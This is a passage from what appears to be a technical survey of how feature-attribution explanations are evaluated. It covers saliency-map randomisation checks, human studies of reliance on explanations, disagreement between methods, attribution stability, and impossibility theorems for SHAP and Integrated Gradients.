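Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, which produces cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM map.

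For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the explanations were compared. After several blocks of layers had been given random weights, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions was similar. But the signs changed, so the correlation between signed attributions fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply slopes by the input, so the black background of a handwritten digit always gets an attribution of zero, and the digit remains visible even if the slopes are random.

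The maps from Guided Backpropagation also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed how edges can appear in a gradient map even without training. In a network with one layer of small filters, a pixel's slope depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units stays the same across a uniform patch of sky and changes at an edge, so the slopes do too. People expect to find the evidence at an object's edges, so a map of edges can look like a good explanation.

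Sarpong and Commey point out that passing the checks is only a minimum requirement. Suppose we replace the loan model's 0.5 and 0.2 with the random numbers 0.1 and −0.4. The applicant's gradient changes from (0, 0, 0.2) to (0, 0, −0.4), so the gradient passes. But it gives no credit to the missed payment or the debt, either before or after the change.

### Does failing depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a sound explanation method can produce similar maps for a trained and an untrained network. In a standard image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct explanation of the trained network should highlight it, and an untrained network may respond to it too. The similarity then results from the image and isn't evidence about the explanation method.

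They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. For the paired photographs, it highlighted both before training and only the relevant one afterward. Plain gradients did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer them to Guided Backpropagation.

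These results show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2018 results. But Yona and Greenfeld relied on judging example maps by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Their argument also doesn't make Guided Backpropagation safe to use on ordinary photographs of single objects, where someone looking at the map still couldn't tell a trained network from a random one.

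Results can also change with the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues randomised an image network and the language model BERT (*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, 2021). For images, leaving out the multiplication by the input roughly halved the similarity between Integrated Gradients maps before and after randomisation. For text, the explanations became dissimilar with or without the multiplication. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions to the many numbers that represent it, and positive and negative values tend to cancel, so the sum doesn't preserve an outline of the input. A method that appears to fail on images may therefore pass on text, though these experiments used only about ten examples of each.

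### Why the test can't rank methods

Many researchers took a larger change under randomisation as a sign of a better explanation. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed that this ranking contradicted another test. Explanations from Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less than those from gradient methods, but they better predicted how the network's output would change when the researchers covered the highest-ranked parts of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches. Some of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they had helped to develop LRP, but they give two reasons for the contradiction that don't depend on that interest.

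One problem is that the test favors noisy explanations. SSIM depends on how much two maps vary together, and two maps of unrelated noise barely do. An explanation made of random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

The other is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain lake surface, the layers above can't either, and a faithful explanation should give the lake no credit before or after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and the weights above them are random, a theorem by Binder and colleagues shows that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger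 one. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues still accept that explanations should depend on the model's parameters. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the parameters changes the explanations, and not to choose between methods that pass.

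### Revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to correct these faults. One revision averages each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. This revision also randomises the network from the input upwards, so that learned lower layers can't keep influencing the result. With the averaging, gradient methods did worse and Guided Backpropagation hardly changed.

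The other revision doesn't compare the maps directly. It measures how much more disordered an explanation becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

To calculate H, we sort the attributions into bins by value and let pᵢ be the share in bin i. If the original attributions are split equally between two bins and the new ones among four, H doubles from log 2 to log 4 and the score is 1. A positive score means the explanation lost some of its structure when the network did.

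This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every task. Random attributions usually ranked low, as they should, but in some settings they beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were by checking whether their results were stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 settings. At least one revision scored higher in every setting, but often by less than the margin of error. The highest score was 0.74.

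All ten methods they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least a little under randomisation. All ten would pass if any change were enough, so even a pass-or-fail test needs a threshold. Researchers also still run the test in different ways. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and also checks whether explanations change when the image's pixels are shuffled. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of an image network, and reports that the maps from one variant of LRP keep almost exactly the same ranking of pixels. If Binder and colleagues are right, the cause could be the intact lower layers or a fault in the method.

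Dembinsky and colleagues describe a check that shifts the input and adjusts the model so that the model's behaviour stays the same. Any change in the explanation is then a fault.

The choice of similarity measure can also reverse a test's result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image network that produces its own heat maps. After the researchers randomised all its weights, the old and new maps no longer agreed on which parts of the image mattered most. Only 10.9% of the patches in the original top tenth stayed in the top tenth, about the 10% expected by chance. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change. Cosine similarity was high because the maps were smooth and had no negative values.

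## Tests with people

Removal tests and known-answer tests compare an explanation with the model. Only experiments with people can show whether reading the explanation helps them understand the model better or make better decisions. But a good result in these experiments doesn't mean the explanation is faithful. The loan applicant might find her letter clear and convincing even if it named the wrong reason.

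### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded: experts use the explanations in their real work, as when doctors diagnose patients.
- Human-grounded: lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- Functionally grounded: no people take part, and researchers compute a score that stands in for quality.

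Experiments with experts give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended computed scores mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments with people had already validated. They did not establish which scores predict usefulness in real work, and most researchers have used the scores without finding out.

### Deciding with a model's help

In a decision study, everyone makes a judgement with the help of a model's prediction, and some people also see an explanation. If the comparison group did not see the prediction, the measured effect of the explanation would include the effect of the prediction.

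Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks. Effects are in standard deviations:

| Comparison | People | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction and explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

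Most of the benefit therefore came from the predictions. If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would mean less than one extra correct answer in 100. Even that may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly from one another. Haag could not analyse whether more accurate explanations helped more, so the averages may mix faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

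*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it compares different experiments, which may also differ in their tasks and participants.

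### When the model is wrong

A small average effect can hide a large gain and a large loss. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, asked 257 medical students in China to diagnose 15 real cases each and paid them for accuracy. The students gave their probabilities before and after seeing advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Some students, chosen at random, also saw an explanation. It raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If the advice is right with probability p, the net gain is

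4.3p − 4.6(1 − p).

At 73.4%, this comes to about 1.9 points. The paper reports 3.2, which matches the first term alone. The gain disappears if the advice is right less than about 52% of the time, so the same explanations could do harm in a hospital where the AI performs poorly.

Following wrong advice is called over-reliance. With explanations, the students acted as if the AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong, both above its true accuracy. Students who were unsure of their own diagnosis gained and lost the most, about 14 points each way. The trade publication DHInsights reports a similar pattern among lay people. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only the answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a language model's explanation.

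Increasing people's trust in a model therefore isn't enough to make an explanation good. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice to follow the model's advice. A good explanation makes people rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong, so a study has to report the two cases separately.

Bad explanations sometimes help people doubt wrong answers more than good ones do. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a language model's reasoning helpful tended to believe its answer, whether or not it was correct. Participants found the reasoning unhelpful for 36% of the questions and trusted those answers less, which helped them because most of those answers were wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people agreed with wrong answers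 less often when the explanation contradicted itself, though they still agreed 69.7% of the time.

#### A faithful explanation that people couldn't use

An older set of experiments showed people the model itself, so faithfulness was not in doubt. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the main experiment, the model used either two or eight features, and people either saw its coefficients or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so the conditions differed only in how the model was presented.

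People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't.

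The likely cause was too much information. When the researchers added a note that these apartments were unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People were also better at correcting the mistakes when they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

### Predicting what the model will do

Simulation studies test understanding more directly by asking people to predict the model's output. In forward simulation, they predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the output after a change to the input.

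The number of correct predictions means little without a comparison. Suppose someone has to predict the decision for each of the eight possible loan applicants. Adding the Shapley values of an applicant's problems to the reference score of 0.2 gives the right decision for six of them. It fails for the two whose only problem is a missed payment or high debt, because it predicts a score of 0.45 instead of 0.7. But the false rule "refuse anyone with at least two problems" also gets six right, and so does answering "refuse" every time.

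#### Explanations with a known amount of error

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled exactly how wrong the explanations were. The researchers invented an AI that classified wavy lines by whether a peak or a valley had been added at one place. The lines had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heat map to find the added one. One group of participants saw a map that fully covered it. For the others, the researchers shifted the map partly to one side without otherwise changing how it looked.

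The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap between the map and the right place | Average accuracy | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Slightly wrong explanations still helped some people. Even with a fully correct map, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the answers right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The comparison between maps that were 100% and 85% correct was inconclusive. Below 70%, further errors made no meaningful difference, so a method could improve its faithfulness score considerably in that range without helping its readers.

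People judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, where accuracy was close to chance, 37% of participants still said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw correct maps. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a badly wrong map is worse than none. Other experiments that Baer and colleagues review suggest that wrong explanations can do harm. In one, deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another, on architectural styles, people who had seen wrong explanations also did worse later without the AI.

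#### Simulation with real explanation methods

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested LIME, anchors and three other methods on 32 students. The students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again.

The test cases were different from the explained examples, because a LIME explanation of a test case would have revealed the answer. The researchers balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. The students also had to answer every question. In an earlier test of anchors, people could skip cases, which favours explanations that cover only a few.

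LIME raised students' accuracy by 11 percentage points, give or take about 9, with tables of personal data. With film reviews, the gain was only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Explanations based on similar known cases raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. That gain and LIME's gain with tables were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and one such result would be expected by chance. Students gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of several methods, though it didn't clearly help them predict anything.

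### Finding a fault in the model

Developers often use explanations to look for faults, as the students did with the classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves. Studies of this task have a clear measure of success, because the researchers know what the fault is. But the task is easier than in practice if participants know there is a fault to find. In the experiment with the dog classifiers, people rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and a tool that tested for the cue by name.

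Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, describes work by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists misused tools such as SHAP and relied on them too much. He also describes an experiment in which participants edited hotel reviews to make the language model BERT less confident in its classification, while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients didn't help them do this, but the coefficients of a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions helped significantly. The linear model can't have matched BERT everywhere, but its coefficients showed people which words usually mattered, which was what they needed for the task.

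### Ratings and placebo explanations

The easiest study to run asks people whether they like, understand or trust an explanation. According to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 of 90 studies on trust and explainability measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used language models to write text to go with charts of explanations. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. People felt they understood the charts better, but these ratings don't measure whether they did.

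Researchers can test whether the content of an explanation matters by giving some people a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. One group read placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", another read informative explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and a third got only the recommended move. The two kinds of explanation received similar satisfaction ratings, but people who read the informative ones did better on later puzzles.

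Placebo explanations can also change behaviour. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites one study in which they made people agree with an AI classifier much more often, and another in which they caused misplaced trust. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that written summaries of SHAP values raised readers' confidence but not their accuracy, and that placebo text also raised confidence. The readers in that study were language models standing in for people, so the result still needs testing with human readers.

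Each comparison group answers a different question:

| What the comparison group sees | What a difference in results would show |
|---|---|
| the prediction alone | the explanation has an effect, though any text or picture might have had it |
| a placebo | the information in the explanation matters |
| a random or deliberately wrong explanation | it matters whether that information is correct |
| an explanation written by a person | how the method compares with human help |

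Wrong explanations have to look as convincing as correct ones, or people may reject them for their appearance. This is difficult with photographs of birds, where people can see for themselves that an explanation doesn't fit, but it was easier with Baer and colleagues' wavy lines.

Even a good placebo test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The researchers wrote the chess explanations from their own knowledge of the game. The statement about the fork was true of the position and taught people something, but it didn't describe how the computer chose the move.

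### Usefulness as the standard

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve a decision. One practical advantage is that accuracy on a task is easier to define than faithfulness, whose tests often disagree.

The paper reanalysed two experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations helped little. The reanalysis suggests that the explanations in the second experiment contained almost no information about the right answer that people didn't already have. So when explanations help little, that doesn't prove that people misread them or that the explanations were unfaithful.

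Explanations can also improve decisions indirectly. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two paid experiments in which experts could make predictions themselves or delegate them to an AI. Experts who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively.

This standard is limited because each result applies only to the people, model and mix of cases in the experiment. The medical students' explanations were useful on average because GPT-4 was usually right, and the average would have been different with a worse model. Usefulness also can't replace faithfulness when the purpose is to find out what the model did. A letter that helped the loan applicant improve her finances would still break the law if it gave reasons the lender hadn't used. Even Moshkovitz and colleagues, who call for tests of usefulness,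 consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, since an explanation presented as describing a model should be consistent with it.

Baer and colleagues suggest an experiment that would separate an explanation's accuracy about the model from its accuracy about the task. Their invented AI always followed the correct rule, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also accurate about the task. A real model may rely on something irrelevant, in which case a faithful explanation would be wrong about the task. Researchers could vary the AI's errors and the explanation's errors separately to see whether people notice bad reasoning when an explanation describes it correctly, and whether an explanation that fits the task but not the model helps or misleads them.

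## Why methods disagree, and what has been proved impossible

Explaining the same prediction with two methods often produces two different lists of important features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies about this. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the numbers themselves, because LIME's weights and SHAP values aren't directly comparable. They considered two explanations to disagree if the top features differed, if the order of those features differed, or if a feature counted for the prediction in one and against it in the other.

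### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share of the top k that they also put in the same position. If one explanation lists income, debt and age, and another lists income, age and debt, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3. Rank correlation compares the order of all the features and runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

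They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used enough samples that adding more barely changed the results, so sampling noise can't explain most of the disagreement.

| Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| neural network that predicts COMPAS risk ratings from seven features | all 15 pairs of methods | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants |
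| network that sorts news by topic | top 11 words | rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
| image network, regions as features | LIME and Kernel SHAP | rank correlation of 0.90 |
| image network, pixels as features | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | rank correlation of 0.001 |

The high agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is weak evidence that either is right, because both fit a linear model to the network's outputs on images with some regions hidden.

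On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Methods can disagree like this even when they all work correctly. In the earlier example of two investments, the one with the steeper slope had contributed less to the final capital. The gradient therefore ranks it first, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero rank it second.

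Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the value function, the reference input or the range of altered inputs. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct until these choices have been specified. Their argument applies to methods that compute what they are supposed to, not to disagreements caused by ordinary faults such as running LIME with too few samples.

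People seldom settle a disagreement by working out which question they want answered. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, people chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient × input only 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent, and that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the fourteen people who said they also met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

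Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to adjust the amount of agreement during training. This training changes the model, so it can't help explain one already in use. Even when the methods agree, their explanations may not answer the question the user has.

### Small changes that leave the prediction alone

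A single method can also give different explanations for two nearly identical inputs that get the same prediction. To measure this fairly, researchers have to exclude pairs with different predictions, because a different prediction may need a different explanation.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, did this for about 70,000 images and four networks. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it sideways, brightened it, added noise or compressed it. They then compared the explanations before and after, but only if the network still chose the same class. These are the average results for ImageNet, with the rank correlations converted from the paper's scale of 0 to 1 back to the usual one:

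| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top 100 values in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | about 48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | about 11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | about 7 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | about 13 |

The last column is a strict test, because each image has 150,528 colour values and a neighbouring pixel counts as a different one. Rotating or shifting an image moves the object, but the researchers compared the maps without realigning them, so an explanation that correctly followed the object would lose points. Grad-CAM loses fewer because its maps are enlarged from a coarse grid, often seven squares by seven.

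The results for the other two datasets are less reliable. The researchers hadn't trained the networks on those datasets, and fewer than 1% of the shifted, brightened or compressed images kept their original class.

Keeping the class the same isn't always enough, because the score may still change. Without her short credit history, the loan applicant would still be refused, but her score would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. The attribution for the short history should then fall from 0.2 to 0. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) addresses this when testing systems that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. It makes very small changes to measurements such as traffic rate, and accepts a change only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence stays about the same.

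Random changes can miss the worst case because an image can change in too many directions to try them all. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly adjusts the input to make its attribution map less like the original map, without changing the predicted class. Under this test, the paper's own variant of Integrated Gradients was on average about 90 times more stable on ImageNet than the next-best method.

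Such a result is not evidence of faithfulness, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out for their own scores. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. Sometimes a correct explanation has to change suddenly. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores below 0.4 or above 0.6 on some feature. The smallest change that would get an applicant approved is a decrease for someone at 0.49 and an increase for someone at 0.51. An attribution that shows this direction and varies continuously must pass through zero somewhere between them, where it indicates no direction. Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that continuous attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail in this way near a decision boundary.

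### What a total can't reveal about a slope

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves a broader theorem showing that the failure also occurs away from boundaries. For many kinds of model, including ordinary neural networks, attributions from SHAP or Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing for predicting how the model's output would respond to a small change in one feature.

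The problem already appears with a single feature t. Take two models:

f(t) = t and f(t) = 4t − 3t².

Both models output 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. With t = 0 as the reference and t = 1 as the input, completeness requires t's attribution to be 1 in both cases, because t is the only feature and the output changes by 1. But the slopes at t = 1 are 1 and −2. Lowering t to 0.9 lowers the first model's output to 0.9 and raises the second's to 1.17, so someone who wants a lower output cannot tell from the attribution whether to lower t.

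#### The theorem as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. A test is any rule that looks at the attributions and rejects the first hypothesis with some probability. They judge the rule by two numbers:

- Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, in the worst case among all models for which it is true.
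- Sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting the first hypothesis, in the worst case among all models for which the second is true.

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. Always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. All such guesses add up to 1, and the theorem states that no rule based on the attributions can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

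The theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. The theorem also requires that the reference isn't confined to the small region of interest, and that the class of models is rich enough to fit either hypothesis inside that region and a piecewise linear function outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this last condition.

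The proof extends the example with t. Suppose the output at the input is 0.9, and we want a model that rises there and gives the feature an attribution of 0.3. We draw a rising line near the input, then bend it at some distance from the input so that the output at the reference is 0.6. If the model depends on no other feature, the attribution must be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. We can do the same with a falling line. The two models behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same attributions, so any rule that uses only the attributions must reject the first hypothesis with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

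#### How far the worst case extends

This result describes the worst case, and attributions may be much more reliable for a particular model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages for a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They report that at x = 1, the attribution and the slope have different signs between a quarter and a half of the time.

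That range depends more on the reference than their statement of the result implies. If n is 2 and the reference inputs are −0.8 and 0.8 equally often, the signs differ in about 31% of cases. If the only reference is 0.8, which also meets the stated conditions, they differ in about 2%. When the reference is close to the input, the total change indicates the slope more accurately.

If the region is small enough, the gradient reliably distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does, which the theorem shows that methods that are complete and linear can't do. For the loan applicant's missed payment, for example, the gradient is correctly zero, while the Shapley value is 0.25. Over larger regions, the gradient can fail too.

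Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which the researchers made this mistaken inference. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. This doesn't follow in general, because effects can cancel in the average, but the study's conclusions may still be correct.

#### A common misreading

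Some later papers describe the theorem incorrectly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that it proves "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, and the theorem is about methods with both properties. It shows that these properties don't make an attribution a reliable guide to how the model behaves near the input.

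### Eight datasets, and asking the model directly

Real networks are trained on particular data with a particular procedure, so they might avoid the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including credit applications and the origins of wines, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained predictions for 20 cases. To find the true answer, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's output.

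They then tried to use the attributions to tell whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, as someone might ask about a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

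The image results are weaker evidence because the features were single pixels, and the researchers checked only ten per case. They also had to estimate a pixel's SHAP value by hiding whole groups of pixels. People usually look at larger areas of a heat map, which this experiment didn't test. The experiments on tabular data are closer to how people use SHAP in lending or medicine.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to change the feature and look at the output. Kernel SHAP already queries the model many times, but it combines the outputs into averages that no longer show how the model responds near the input. One query is enough to find out whether the loan applicant would get her loan if her missed payment were cleared.

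Questions about many features or a whole range of values need more queries. The researchers ask, for example, whether changing ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 random queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, because otherwise the queries could miss a narrow spike. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Altered inputs can also be off-distribution, so the answers may describe cases that never occur.

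### Equally good models with different rankings

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a single trained model. In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues published one about what happens when a developer retrains the model. They consider rankings of features over a whole dataset, for example by the average size of each feature's SHAP values, and ask for three properties:

- Faithful to each model: if a model's attributions put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
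- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could have produced.
- Decisive: the ranking puts every pair of features in some order, without ties.

The third property is called "complete" in the paper, but it is unrelated to attributions adding up to a difference in output. The first property is narrower than faithfulness in general, because it assumes that each model's attributions are correct.

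The theorem assumes that training can produce two models that rank some pair of correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose one credit model gives income the larger attribution and an equally good one gives it to the debt ratio. The proof then takes three steps:

1. A decisive ranking has to put one of them first, say income.
2. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so income comes first for the second model too.
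3. The second model gives the debt ratio the larger attribution, so a faithful ranking has to put the debt ratio first. This contradicts step 2.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The conclusion therefore follows from the assumption, but Lean can't verify that the assumption holds for a given lender's data.

The assumption holds if two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the attributions swapped. Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone isn't enough for the assumption to hold. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of features with correlations of about 0.5 or more, but retraining didn't make the ranking within any pair unstable. For example, applicants' ages and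 the lengths of their credit histories had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions.

#### How common the problem is

To find out how often rankings change in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed between models. They used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees. In 71 of the datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable.

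One pair is enough for a dataset to count toward the 68%, even if neither feature matters much, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Datasets with more features also have more pairs. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. With other training settings on eight of the datasets, it ranged from 50% to 75%. But some important features do change places. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons.

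#### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value and they tie in the ranking. This makes the ranking stable, but it no longer puts every pair of features in order. Averages from a limited number of models are never exactly equal, so the method needs a statistical test to decide which differences are small enough to count as ties.

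In an artificial dataset, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of reversals from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. The paper's summary promises less than 1% with 25 models, but its own results don't support this in general. For the two breast cancer measures, the order still reversed 29.8% of the time with 25 models. To keep reversals to about 5%, the number of models has to be at least

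2.71 · σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the average difference between the two features' attributions and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If Δ is 0.15 times σ, this comes to about 120 models.

The averaged ranking describes what models trained this way tend to rely on, which helps a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease. It may not describe the model in use. In the earlier example where late fees always accompany missed payments, one model uses only the payments and an equally accurate one uses only the fees. With independent filling-in, their Shapley values for payments and fees are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) for an applicant with both, so the average is (0.25, 0.25). A lender that deployed the first model but reported the average would give the fees as a reason, although its model never uses them.

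### What follows for a single prediction

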